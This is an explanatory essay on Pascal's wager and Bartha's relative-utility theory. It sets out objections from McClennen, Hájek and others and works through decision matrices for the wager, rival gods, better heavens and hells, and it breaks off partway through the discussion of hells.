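# Bartha's relative utilities: Pascal's wager and infinite value without infinite numbers

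## Pascal's wager and the trouble with infinite utility

Pascal's wager is an argument for taking steps to believe in God. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal left it among the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He argued that belief is the better bet, because the believer stands to gain an infinitely happy life and stakes only something finite. He did not try to prove there that God exists. The argument is among the earliest in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome of an act is uncertain, but the standard form of that theory does not allow infinite value. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) proposed measuring how good outcomes are compared with one another instead of giving each a value of its own. With this method, called relative utility, he answers objections that philosophers had raised against the wager over the previous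 two decades or so.

### The standard wager

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek counts four arguments in Pascal's notes. The name "Pascal's wager" usually refers to the third, which modern writers present as a table of utilities, numbers that represent how much a person values each outcome.

| Choice | If there is a God | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
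| Wagering for | ∞ | f2 |
| Wagering against | f3 | f4 |

The infinite entry stands for salvation, and f2, f3 and f4 can be any finite numbers. Some readers replace f3 with minus infinity, for damnation, but Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect, which favours a finite value. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, understands wagering for God as adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death, so a momentary resolution does not count.

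The argument has three premises:

1. The table describes the choice.
2. God's existence has some positive probability q, however small. (An infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but below every positive real number, is not small enough to be interesting here; Pascal excluded it.)
3. A rational person performs the act with the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities an act might yield, each multiplied by its probability.

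The two expected utilities are then:

- Wager for God: q × ∞ + (1 − q) × f2 = ∞
- Wager against God: q × f3 + (1 − q) × f4, which is finite

So a rational person wagers for God. The first line depends on two rules for calculating with ∞. Multiplying ∞ by a positive number leaves it unchanged, and so does adding a finite number to it.

Pascal's argument depends on salvation having infinite utility. Suppose the probability q that God exists is one in a thousand, a life of wagering for God is worth 10 if there is no God, and a life without the wager is worth 50 either way. If salvation were worth 10,000, wagering for God would have an expected utility of 10 + 9.99 = 19.99, well below 50. If salvation is worth ∞, wagering has the higher expected utility, even if q is one in a trillion. Only someone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero avoids this conclusion, since zero times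 infinity counts as zero.

Critics have attacked every premise. According to the many-gods objection, Pascal's reasoning supports belief in any god who offers an infinite reward, including gods who reward only their own followers. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Replies to him mostly concern whether some gods are more probable than others.

### Why maximize expected utility?

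The third premise needs a defence, because it isn't obvious why anyone should care about a weighted average. One old defence is that average winnings tend towards the expectation over many repetitions, but this is of little use to Pascal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek points out that the strong law of large numbers assumes a finite expectation. The weak law may allow an infinite one, but it concerns endless runs of trials, and a person makes this wager once.

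The usual defence starts from preferences instead. Bartha, following a textbook by Michael Resnik, lists five conditions on how a person ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes:

- Ordering. The person can compare any two outcomes, and the comparisons are consistent: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Better prizes. With the probabilities fixed, swapping one prize in a gamble for a better one improves the gamble.
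- Better chances. With the prizes fixed, the gamble with the higher probability of the better prize is the better gamble.
- Compound gambles. Only the overall probabilities matter. A half chance of a ticket that has a half chance of winning is as good as a quarter chance of winning.
- Continuity, also called the Archimedean condition. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

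Continuity lets us turn a ranking into numbers. Suppose someone prefers a month in Rome to a weekend by the sea, and the weekend to staying at home. We can assign Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. Continuity implies that there is some probability p at which this person would be indifferent between the weekend and a gamble that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise. If p is 0.4, the weekend has utility 0.4. The other conditions ensure that numbers found this way are consistent with one another.

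The Expected Utility Theorem makes this exact. For anyone whose preferences meet all five conditions there is a function u, with real numbers as its values, that ranks outcomes just as the person does. It also satisfies

u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B).

The utility of a gamble, in other words, is its expected utility. We can choose the zero and unit of u freely, as we can for a temperature scale, but everything else about u is fixed. The third premise rests on this result, because a rational person tries to satisfy their preferences as well as possible, and for someone who meets the five conditions, the act with the greatest expected utility is the one they most prefer. Without those conditions, the best gamble might be one with a lower expected utility.

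### McClennen's incompatibility objection

In 1994 the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that Pascal cannot consistently hold both the first premise and the third. Infinite utility violates conditions that the theorem requires, and without the theorem nothing supports the rule of maximizing expected utility. Bartha works through three violations.

First, improving a prize may not raise a gamble's expected utility if another prize is infinitely valuable. Suppose A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth infinitely much. One gamble gives an equal chance of C or A, and another gives an equal chance of C or B. The second should be better because B is worth more than A, but both have infinite expected utility, so a person who goes by expected utility must be indifferent between them.

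Infinite utility also violates the Better chances principle, as an example Richard Jeffrey gave in 1983 shows. One act brings a 0.99 probability of heaven, another a 0.01 probability, and everything else at stake is finite. Anyone who wants heaven should strongly prefer the first act, but both acts have infinite expected utility, since 0.99 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ are both ∞.

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson imagine a gamble between salvation and $0, with a dial that sets the probability of salvation. The person prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to $0, so by continuity some setting should make the gamble worth exactly $1. No setting does, because the gamble is worth infinitely more than $1 at every probability above zero and less than $1 at zero.

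Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, concludes that the person choosing must violate either the better-chances condition or the rule of maximizing expected utility. He advises Pascal's defenders to give up infinite utility and argue from a large finite reward. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, finds the same problem outside theology, in the St Petersburg gamble, a game whose prizes are all finite but whose expected value is infinite. If +∞ is the only infinite value available, a half chance of playing has the same expected value as playing for certain. Ord's own remedy is to allow many infinite values by using the hyperreal numbers.

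A defender of the wager can reply that rationality does not require continuity, as Hájek and Roy Sorensen have both argued. They have a point, since it is hard to see what is irrational about refusing to trade any chance of heaven for a dollar. But this reply answers only half of McClennen's objection. Even if rational people may violate continuity, the old expected utility theorem does not apply to those who do, so Pascal still needs a reason to maximize expected utility. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, therefore holds that a defence of the third premise needs a new expected utility theorem. McClennen himself left open that someone might find and justify a different principle for infinite cases.

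Continuity is also harder to restore than the other two conditions. Better prizes and better chances fail because ∞ multiplied by any positive probability is still ∞, and a subtler way of representing value might rescue them. Continuity fails as soon as someone prefers every chance of salvation, however slight, to a worldly good. Pascal recommends this preference, so no choice of utilities will restore continuity while probabilities remain ordinary real numbers.

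### The coin toss

Suppose someone grants Pascal all three premises. Antony Duff in 1986, and Hájek at greater length in 2003, argued that the conclusion still does not follow. Their objection depends on mixed strategies, in which a person lets a chance device decide which act to perform. Toss a fair coin, wager for God if it lands heads, and wager against if it lands tails. The expected utility is

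½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞,

exactly that of wagering outright. A lottery with a million tickets does as well, if the person wagers for God only when ticket number one wins: a millionth of infinity is infinity. The third premise therefore gives no reason to prefer the outright wager to the lottery.

Hájek extends the objection to every action. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer might still end up a believer, and so might a devil worshipper who does everything possible to avoid it. If these outcomes have positive probability, going for a beer and worshipping the devil also have infinite expected utility. Hájek concludes that "for every rational agent, every action has maximal expected utility." This stronger result assumes that a rational person never gives eventual belief a probability of zero. The coin toss doesn't require this assumption, and it is enough to show that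 Pascal's argument is invalid.

One might object that Hájek has added rows to a table that had only two. He replies that decision theorists list the pure acts and take mixtures of them as given, and that if the table did exclude mixtures, the argument would still be unsound because its first premise would be false. Bradley Monton offers a more interesting defence. He argues that if the coin lands tails, the person is back where they started, so tossing again is rational for the same reason as before. Someone who keeps tossing will, with probability 1, eventually wager for God. Robertson replied in 2012 with a strategy that avoids this result. The person rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, and wagers for God only if some die lands on 1. The probability of never wagering is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which converges to one half. Kenny Easwaran and Monton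 restored the result by allowing uncountably many rolls, which they concede nobody could carry out. Even if Monton is right about where a persistent gambler will end up, his defence does not give the outright wager a higher expected utility than the first toss.

Rejecting the premises may not avoid the problem either. In what Hájek calls "Pascal's Revenge", a person thinks Pascal is probably wrong but assigns a tiny positive probability to his being right about the whole decision problem. Multiplying that probability by infinity still gives infinity, so every act again has the same expected utility.

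### Schlesinger's principle

The obvious remedy, which George Schlesinger proposed in 1994, is to choose the act with the higher probability of winning when two acts offer the same prize or equally valuable prizes, even if the prize is infinite. The outright wager then beats the coin toss, and the coin toss beats the lottery. It is hard to disagree with this verdict. Nobody would hesitate over the choice Jackson and Rogers offer in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* between two equally happy heavens, one with a probability of 0.000001 and the other with 0.999999, where the alternative in each case is annihilation.

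Sorensen objected that the principle is ad hoc. Maximizing expected utility is justified by a theorem about preferences, while Schlesinger's rule is supported only by the cases it was made for. The rule also extends the better-chances condition to infinite prizes, and ∞ violates that condition. A person who follows the rule prefers one act to another although the two have equal expected utility, so expected utility no longer represents that person's preferences. Schlesinger has the right answer to the coin toss, but he needs a theory of value that supports it. Hájek and Jackson add the practical worry that if people can only raise or lower their chances of coming to wager for God, it is unclear whether trying, intending, or something else raises them most.

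### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek set two requirements for any repaired version of the wager. The first, Overriding Utility, is that the utility of salvation must outweigh everything else in the calculation, so that the exact probability of God's existence does not matter. The second, Distinguishable Expectations, is that a strategy less likely to end in wagering for God must have a smaller expectation.

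Both requirements are easier to meet than one might expect. Hájek meets them by giving salvation a finite utility. Suppose the most sceptical person in Pascal's audience gives God's existence a probability of one in a million, every worldly outcome is worth 50, and salvation is worth a billion. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of about 1,050, the coin toss about 550, and wagering against God 50. Surreal numbers also meet both requirements, as do lexicographic utilities, which rank heavenly goods above all earthly ones.

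These repairs give up the idea that nothing could be better than salvation. A billion and one is more than a billion, and the richer number systems likewise always contain a value greater than the one chosen for salvation. Pascal wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and that those who win the wager gain everything. Hájek calls a value reflexive under addition if it stays the same when a finite amount is added to it, and reflexive under multiplication if it stays the same when multiplied by any positive probability. Pascal needs the first property, so that nothing is better than salvation, but not the second, so that the wager still beats the coin toss. The symbol ∞ has both properties, and the repaired values have neither.

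Ordinary arithmetic makes the combination look impossible. If salvation has value S and nothing is better, doubling S should add nothing, so 2S = S. Halving both sides gives S = ½S, which again makes a coin toss for salvation worth as much as salvation itself.

One could give up the theological claim that salvation is unsurpassable. Michael Rota suggests that salvation may be the best thing for human beings as they are, even if greater goods are conceivable. Jackson and Rogers find it far more plausible that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good beats a 0.1 chance of it than that salvation is unsurpassable. Hájek had considered a limit on how much good a human being can enjoy, and replied that the question then becomes why God would create people with that limit and not a higher one. Giving up the claim may not matter much to a reader who wants only a good argument for religious commitment, but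 it does matter to a defender of Pascal's own argument. Hájek saw no prospect of a value that is unsurpassable and yet worth more at a higher probability, and he wagered that "any future version of the argument will succumb to this dilemma."

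## Bartha's proposal to replace infinite values with utility ratios

Hájek's dilemma arises for theories that give each outcome its own utility. Bartha accepts Hájek's reasoning about such theories but gives up that assumption. His theory assigns numbers only to comparisons of how good A is relative to B, measured from a third outcome Z. Preference is still a relation between two outcomes, and Bartha does not claim that the new way of representing it has metaphysical significance.

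### Ratios of utility

For someone whose preferences meet all five conditions of expected utility theory, relative utility is an ordinary ratio:

U(A,B;Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)].

Z is the base-point, a fallback outcome that ranks no higher than A or B. In the holiday example, Rome had a utility of 1, the weekend by the sea 0.4, and staying at home 0. With staying at home as the base-point, Rome is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as good as the weekend.

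This ratio does not depend on the utility scale. If we multiply every utility in the example by 10 and add 50, Rome is worth 60, the weekend 54 and home 50. These numbers represent the same preferences. The simple ratio 60/54 is about 1.1, but it is meaningless because it depends on the arbitrary 50. The ratio of differences is (60 − 50)/(54 − 50), which is 2.5 again. In general, if u′ = au + b for some positive a, the subtractions cancel b and the division cancels a.

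The ratio depends on the choice of base-point. If the fallback were a week in hospital, with a utility of −1 on the original scale, Rome would be only 2/1.4, or about 1.4, times as good as the weekend. As Hájek and Jackson explain, the theory needs a base-point because there is no worst possible option to serve as a natural zero. As long as continuity holds, changing the base-point never changes the ranking of the acts.

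So far the ratios add nothing to ordinary utilities, since anyone who knows the ratios can recover a utility function by giving one outcome a utility of 1 and reading off the rest. The two stop being equivalent only when continuity fails, and then the formula above doesn't help, because putting ∞ into it can produce ∞/∞. Bartha therefore defines relative utility directly from preferences among gambles, an approach that goes back to Frank Ramsey.

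### Defining relative utility from preferences

Bartha's first definition says when a relative utility is infinite. Suppose that A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as Z. Then:

U(A,B;Z) = ∞ if and only if, for every probability p above zero, a gamble that gives A with probability p and Z otherwise is at least as good as getting B for certain.

The defining condition uses only preferences and ordinary probabilities. For example, someone for whom salvation is infinitely good relative to a happy secular life would give up that life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of salvation, knowing that they would almost certainly get a bleak secular life instead.

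To cover the finite cases as well, Bartha uses an α-value, which locates one outcome between two others. If an outcome Q ranks between P and R, it can be compared with gambles that give R with probability k and P otherwise. These gambles improve as k rises from 0 to 1, and α is the probability at which they go from being worse than Q to being better. For example, the weekend by the sea has an α-value of 0.4 between home and Rome.

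If continuity holds, the gamble at α is as good as Q. Bartha's lemma shows that a unique α exists even without continuity, although the preference may then switch at α with no point of indifference. The probability dial that Hájek and Jackson describe is an example. The person switches from the dollar to the gamble as soon as the dial rises above zero, so the dollar has an α-value of 0 between nothing and salvation.

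The full definition of U(A,B;Z) then has three clauses:

- If A and B are equally good, it is 1.
- If B is better than A, it is the α-value of A between Z and B.
- If A is better than B, it is 1/α, where α is the α-value of B between Z and A, and 1/0 counts as ∞.

A relative utility of 1 does not always mean that two outcomes are equally good. Suppose someone prefers salvation after a comfortable life to salvation after a hard one, but would not accept any risk of missing salvation to gain the comfort. On a scale from a bleak secular life (Z) to the comfortable route to salvation, the harder route then has an α-value of 1. Bartha calls a person "relatively indifferent" between two such outcomes because any preference between them is too slight to justify any risk of ending up with Z.

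### The new expected utility theorem

Bartha's main result, Theorem 6, assumes that a person's preferences meet the conditions of ordering, better prizes, better chances and compound gambles, though Bartha derives better chances from the other three. It also assumes that the person is not indifferent between all outcomes, but it doesn't assume continuity. Under these assumptions, exactly one relative utility function satisfies a list of properties that ordinary ratios also have, provided that Z ranks no higher than the other outcomes.

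Its values are non-negative real numbers or ∞. A value above 1 implies that the person prefers A to B, and a value below 1 that the person prefers B to A. Swapping A and B turns the value into its reciprocal. The most important property is linearity in the first place:

U(A with probability p, otherwise A′; B; Z) = p × U(A,B;Z) + (1 − p) × U(A′,B;Z).

In other words, the relative utility of a gamble is its expected relative utility. This rule serves the same role as the old theorem's equation for gambles in ordinary decision theory, and it holds even if some of the values are infinite.

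The proof for Pascal's case shows how linearity can hold without continuity. Consider a gamble that gives salvation with probability p and an earthly good otherwise. The earthly good is at least as good as Z, so the gamble is at least as good as one that gives salvation with probability p and Z otherwise. Its utility relative to salvation is therefore at least p. For the upper limit, take any small positive number k. The earthly good is no better than a chance k of salvation with Z otherwise. Substituting that chance for the earthly good cannot make the gamble worse, and it raises the total probability of salvation to p + (1 − p)k. The relative utility is therefore at most p + (1 − p)k. Since this is true for every k above zero, the relative utility is exactly p.

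### Choosing relative to the best outcome

Relative utility takes three arguments, so a decision rule must fix two of them before it can score acts. Bartha shows that it is enough to fix a base-point and use the best outcome in the decision as the standard of comparison. The rule, which he states as Corollary 9, works as follows for a decision with finitely many acts and states:

1. Choose a base-point Z that ranks no higher than any outcome in the table.
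2. Find the best outcome, O, and replace each entry in the table with its utility relative to O. The result is the relative decision matrix.
3. Multiply the entries in each row by the probabilities of the states, and add them up.
4. Choose the act with the highest total.

Bartha's slogan for this rule is "maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome." Because the best outcome is the standard, no entry in the matrix can exceed 1, so ∞ never appears in the calculation. If several outcomes tie for best, using any of them as the standard gives the same matrix. When continuity holds, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility on a scale where Z is worth 0 and the best outcome is worth 1.

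An act with the highest total is Z-optimal, meaning that no alternative beats it by a margin that is non-negligible relative to Z. Every best act is Z-optimal, but a Z-optimal act need not be the best. Suppose one gamble offers an equal chance of salvation or a bleak life, and a second offers an equal chance of salvation or a happy life. Both score ½ relative to salvation, although the better-prizes condition requires a preference for the second. According to Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha's rule is to prefer one option to another if and only if their utility ratio is greater than 1. This is slightly too strong, because a person can prefer the second gamble to the first even though their ratio is exactly 1.

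For ties, Bartha adds a second step: delete any act that another one dominates, raise the base-point to the level of the worst remaining outcome, and calculate again. This settles the example, but not every tie. Suppose two religious orders offer the same chance of salvation, but one gives a better earthly life in peacetime and the other in war. Neither dominates, and the earthly entries remain 0 from any earthly base-point. The better-prizes condition still implies that the order with the better earthly prospects is the better choice, since the chance of salvation is equal, but the matrix relative to salvation cannot show this. In many decisions, including the standard wager, only one act is Z-optimal, so it must be the best.

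### The wager recalculated

Suppose the probability that God exists is q = 0.001. Wagering for God is worth 2 if God does not exist, and wagering against is worth 5 if God exists and 10 if not. The base-point is an earthly outcome worth 0. Salvation is valued only relative to other outcomes. The person is willing to give up any of these earthly outcomes for any chance of salvation, so salvation has infinite utility relative to each of them, and each has utility 0 relative to salvation.

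| Relative to salvation | God exists (0.001) | No God (0.999) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering for God is the only Z-optimal act, so it is the best. This holds for every positive q. Even if q were one in a trillion, wagering would score one in a trillion and refusing would score 0.

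This answers the invalidity objection. A mixed strategy that leads to wagering with probability p scores p × q, which is less than q unless p is 1. The lottery with a million tickets scores one in a billion. The theory can also compare the wager with the coin toss, even though both have infinite ordinary expected utility. Measured from Z, the wager is 0.001/0.0005 = 2 times as good. Schlesinger's principle gave the same result, but here it follows from general conditions on preference.

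Bartha answers the incompatibility objection by replacing the wager's third premise. Under the new premise, a person maximizes expected utility relative to the best outcome, rather than expected utility itself. Theorem 6 supports this rule as the old theorem supported the old one. The better-chances condition now holds for infinite prizes. In Jeffrey's example, a 0.99 probability of heaven scores 0.99 and a 0.01 probability scores 0.01. The better-prizes condition also holds, though the scores do not always reflect the preferences it requires, as with the two gambles that both score ½. Bartha gives up only the continuity condition, which Pascal's preferences violate anyway.

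The recalculated wager also meets both of Hájek's requirements for a repaired argument. Salvation outweighs every earthly good, and a lower probability of wagering gives a lower score. Bartha maintains that the wager meets these requirements without making salvation surpassable, but that claim needs separate examination.

### Sobel's complaint

The table of ones and zeros may seem a poor description of what is at stake, because an earthly life worth 10 and one worth 2 both appear as 0. Jordan Howard Sobel raised this objection in 1996 to a similar proposal by Richard Swinburne, who had used only the values 1, 0 and −1. Sobel argued that Pascal distinguishes between ordinary goods, but that on a bounded scale that also includes infinite goods, all ordinary goods would have to have the value 0.

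Bartha agrees that this is a good objection to any theory that places all outcomes on a single scale. His own theory has no such scale. Whoever wants to compare earthly goods can choose one of them as the standard, for example the happy secular outcome, in which the person wagers against God and there is no God:

| Relative to the happy secular outcome | God exists (0.001) | No God (0.999) | Expected relative utility |
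|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 0.2 | ∞ |
| Toss a coin | ∞ | 0.6 | ∞ |
| Wager against God | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9995 |

This table again distinguishes the earthly outcomes, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. But the wager and the coin toss once again both score ∞, so the table shows that wagering for God is better than refusing but cannot show that it is better than tossing a coin. Corollary 9 gives the reason for basing the decision on the first table.

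Each table contains information the other lacks, and we can't convert one into the other by multiplication as we could with ordinary utilities. Comparing the life worth 2 with the life worth 10 in this way would mean multiplying 0, the first life's utility relative to salvation, by ∞, salvation's utility relative to the second life. Theorem 6 excludes this case from its rule for multiplying relative utilities. The correct answer, 0.2, comes from the person's preferences between earthly gambles. Bartha's reply to Sobel therefore succeeds because the theory keeps the whole three-place function, and the matrix relative to salvation is only the part of that function that matters for this choice.

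### The preferences that the argument presupposes

This way of defining infinite value changes what the wager can accomplish. The usual argument starts from the infinite utility of salvation and concludes that a small chance of salvation is better than any worldly prize. In Bartha's version, that preference is what it means for salvation to have infinite relative utility. Bartha sees Pascal's task as finding a utility function and a decision rule that rationalize preferences Pascal already has, and says the argument has "no grip whatsoever" on anyone without such preferences.

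A person might be indifferent between the happy secular life and a gamble that gives a 1 in 500 chance of salvation and the base-point outcome otherwise. By Bartha's definition, salvation is then 500 times as good as that life for this person, or 5,000 on the scale where the life is worth 10. Relative to salvation, the earthly outcomes worth 2, 5 and 10 have utilities of 0.0004, 0.001 and 0.002. If q is 0.001, wagering for God scores about 0.0014 and wagering against scores about 0.0020, so under the rule this person should refuse the wager. They should wager for God only if the probability of God's existence is above roughly 0.0016. These preferences are consistent, and Theorem 6 gives the person no reason to change them.

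For someone with Pascalian preferences, it follows almost immediately that wagering for God beats refusing. Refusing can bring nothing better than the happy secular life. By the definition of infinite relative utility, a 0.001 chance of salvation, with the base-point outcome otherwise, is at least as good as that life. Wagering for God is better still because its outcome without salvation is better than the base point. The theory is more useful for comparing wagering with the coin toss, and for showing that a person can hold these preferences and still have a principled rule for choosing.

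The wager also depends on a person's preferences in standard decision theory, so one could object to either version that it is much weaker than Pascal intended. Utilities in the standard theory represent what a person prefers. If a reader doesn't already value salvation infinitely, writing ∞ in the table gives them no reason to. A Pascalian who thinks everyone ought to value it that way needs a separate argument about what is worth wanting.

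Philosophers now use the term "fanaticism" when they debate whether such preferences are reasonable. Nick Bostrom first used it for the view that any chance of an infinite good beats every finite good, but recent authors usually apply it to very large finite goods. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a version limited to rescues, on which a small chance of saving enough people is better than saving a few for certain. Hájek and Jackson regard the wider question as open. Ord doubts that any solution lies in how a theory treats infinite value, because similar problems arise when the stakes are finite but large enough.

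## Choosing among rival gods, better heavens and hells

Diderot's imam and Hájek's coin toss make the same trouble for Pascal. Several acts have infinite expected utility, so expected utility gives no reason to choose between them. Bartha answers both objections in the same way. Suppose two gods, Argle and Bargle, each save their own followers and leave everyone else with an ordinary earthly life. Their heavens are equally good. Measured from an earthly base-point, the relative decision matrix is:

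| Relative to salvation | Argle exists (0.03) | Bargle exists (0.01) | No god (0.96) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for Argle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Wager for Bargle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wager for neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person with these probabilities should wager for Argle, the more probable god. If the two gods were equally probable, the two wagers would be equally good, and both would be better than atheism. Pascal therefore no longer has to assume that every rival god has a probability of zero, an assumption that Bartha calls unjustified and implausible.

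### Gods with other policies

The advice to back the more probable god assumes that every god is jealous, like Argle, and rewards only its own followers. Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, lists gods with other policies. Very nice gods reward everyone, and very perverse gods reward everyone except their own followers. Nice gods reward their own followers and those of some other gods, while perverse gods reward only the followers of some other gods. Indifferent gods reward nobody.

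Bartha's matrix can include any finite number of these gods. The score of a wager is then the total probability of the gods who would reward it:

| Relative to salvation | Jealous god (0.02) | Very nice god (0.05) | Very perverse god (0.03) | No god (0.90) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for the jealous god | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wager for the very nice god | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
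| Wager for the very perverse god | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wager for none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

Wagering on the jealous god is the best choice even though that god is the least probable of the three, because its followers lose nothing if one of the others exists. But if we move 0.03 of the probability from "no god" to a god who saves only atheists, refusing every wager becomes the best choice, with a score of 0.11.

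Critics have often proposed such a god. In 1994, Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober instead described "X-theology", on which atheists go to heaven and theists to hell whether or not God exists. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, distinguishes two versions of the objection that use these possibilities. On the ambitious version, any positive probability of a god who favours sceptics makes unbelief as good a bet as belief, since both have infinite expected utility. Duncan rejects this version because a higher chance of an infinite prize is clearly better than a lower one, and any theory that explains why will also make the probabilities of the gods matter.

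Duncan instead defends a modest version, on which Christian belief beats unbelief only if a god who favours Christians is more probable than a god who favours sceptics, and nobody can show that it is. He represents salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number, but Bartha's matrix yields the same condition. Duncan admits that by common sense the sceptics' god is very improbable, and that no scripture supports it. He replies that the Gospels contain inconsistencies, and that their authors were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. These are reasons to think the Christian god less probable, but it would take much more to make it no more probable than a god no religion believes in. However, a defender of the wager who makes this reply is relying on evidence, and much of the wager's appeal was that it didn't need any.

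Bartha concedes that the argument now depends on probabilities. A person who finds X-theology probable enough should be an atheist, and he is content for theists and atheists to coexist, each acting on their own probabilities. He regards the many-gods objection as a demand to justify those probabilities, which his theory is not meant to do.

Other defenders have tried to exclude invented gods. Jordan dismisses gods without a living religious tradition as "maximally implausible". Pasternack (2012), in an article also called *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, objects that unbelievers have no reason to give tradition this authority, and that earlier theologians lacked much of what we know. He prefers to exclude gods by the formal requirements of a decision table. One requirement is that everyone who makes the same choice gets the same result if the hypothesis is true, which is meant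 to rule out tricksters such as Loki. But with relative utilities, the table can include a Loki who saves a random half of his followers, by entering 0.5 for wagering on him. The requirement also doesn't exclude X-theology or a god of sceptics, since both have stable policies.

### Infinitely many gods

James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to invent gods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined, for each real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. Bartha's test covers only finitely many acts and states, so it cannot include all these gods. It is also impossible to give each of them a positive real probability, because at most ten mutually exclusive gods can have a probability of at least a tenth, at most a hundred can have a probability of at least a hundredth, and so on. Every god with a positive probability would therefore appear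 somewhere in a single numbered list, but no such list can include a god for every real number.

Countably many gods cause less trouble than Cargile's uncountably many. Richard Gale imagined a god who saves people who step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another who requires two, and so on. Oppy notes that a person can give every one of these gods a positive probability, such as 1/2ⁿ for the nth. With Cargile's gods, a person who uses real probabilities must either give zero to all but countably many of them or give some probability to the whole collection while giving each member zero. Bartha has no rule for the second case. Oppy would allow infinitesimal probabilities, but Bartha's theory excludes them.

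Bartha can reply that no one has to give a god a positive probability just because it is logically possible. Oppy agrees in the case of uncountably many gods. A note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that rival gods threaten the wager only if their conditions for salvation are incompatible. Cargile's gods differ in their favourite numbers, but if believing in God is enough for salvation whichever of them exists, they all belong in one column of the table.

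### Better heavens

So far every heaven has been equally good. Now suppose that Argle offers an unending life with a large but finite amount of happiness at every moment, while Bargle offers infinite happiness at every moment. Let r be the utility of Bargle's heaven relative to Argle's, measured from an earthly base-point Z:

r = U(Bargle's heaven, Argle's heaven; Z).

Bargle's heaven is now the best outcome, so it has the value 1 and Argle's heaven has the value 1/r. Wagering for Bargle is better if Bargle's probability exceeds Argle's probability divided by r, or in other words if r times Bargle's probability exceeds Argle's. With the earlier probabilities, this happens when r is above 3:

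| r | Wager for Argle (0.03) | Wager for Bargle (0.01) | Better wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Argle |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.01 | Bargle |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.01 | Bargle |

Bartha favours r = 1. If r were infinite, a person would give up the certainty of Argle's heaven for a gamble that offered any chance of Bargle's heaven and otherwise only a short earthly life. That person would be risking an eternity of happiness, whereas Pascal's original wagerer risks only finite goods.

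The Parallax Postulate generalizes this judgement. If, seen from Z, outcome A is infinitely good relative to something better than Z, then any outcome at least as good as A has a relative utility of 1 to A. The name comes from astronomy. As the earth moves round the sun, nearby stars shift against the background, but very distant stars keep the same positions relative to one another, even if one of them is much farther away. The postulate covers only outcomes that are not gambles. A half chance of Argle's heaven is also infinitely better than any earthly good, but certainty of that heaven is twice as good as the half chance.

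Under the postulate, one should always wager on the more probable of two jealous gods, however much better the other's heaven is. Bartha offers the postulate as prudent advice, and his only argument for it is the analogy. The postulate also requires an extreme preference, since someone with r = 1 would refuse to exchange Argle's heaven for a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of Bargle's heaven and an earthly life otherwise.

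Bartha calls r = ∞ "the only real alternative" to the postulate, but his definition of relative utility also allows a middle position, in which r is finite but greater than 1. If someone is indifferent between Argle's heaven for certain and a one-in-five chance of Bargle's with Z otherwise, then r = 5. Both heavens can still be infinitely better than every earthly good. Such a person's choice between the gods depends on both their probabilities and r. With a lexicographic utility that has a separate top entry for Bargle's kind of happiness, by contrast, Bargle is always the better choice.

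The value of r also depends on the fallback. Bartha imagines an angel who already has a modest kind of immortality. The angel would not fall back to a short earthly life after losing a gamble, so Bartha finds r = ∞ reasonable in that case.

### Hells

Damnation creates a new difficulty for ordinary expected utility. If a god saves some people and damns others, an act can have an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Bartha's theory requires a base-point that ranks no higher than any outcome, so damnation becomes the base-point, with a value of 0, and salvation still has a value of 1. Earthly life is somewhere between them, and its value depends on how much risk of hell a person would accept for a chance of heaven.

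Let e be the utility of an earthly life relative to salvation, measured from damnation. If e = 0.5, the person is indifferent between an earthly life and a coin toss between heaven and hell. For simplicity, treat all earthly lives as equally good. Bartha thinks that nobody would risk hell even for the sake of heaven, which means that e = 1, and the Parallax Postulate gives the same value. (Strictly, the postulate applies only if there is some fate slightly better than damnation, such as damnation with a day's rest, relative to which earthly life is infinitely good.)

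In the simplest cases, e makes no difference. If there is one god who damns unbelievers, wagering for that god is best. If two gods both damn everyone but their own followers, wagering for the more probable one is best. But e can determine which wager is best if only one of the gods is harsh. Suppose a harsh god has a probability of 0.001, and a benign god, who saves followers and leaves others with an earthly life, has a probability of 0.3.

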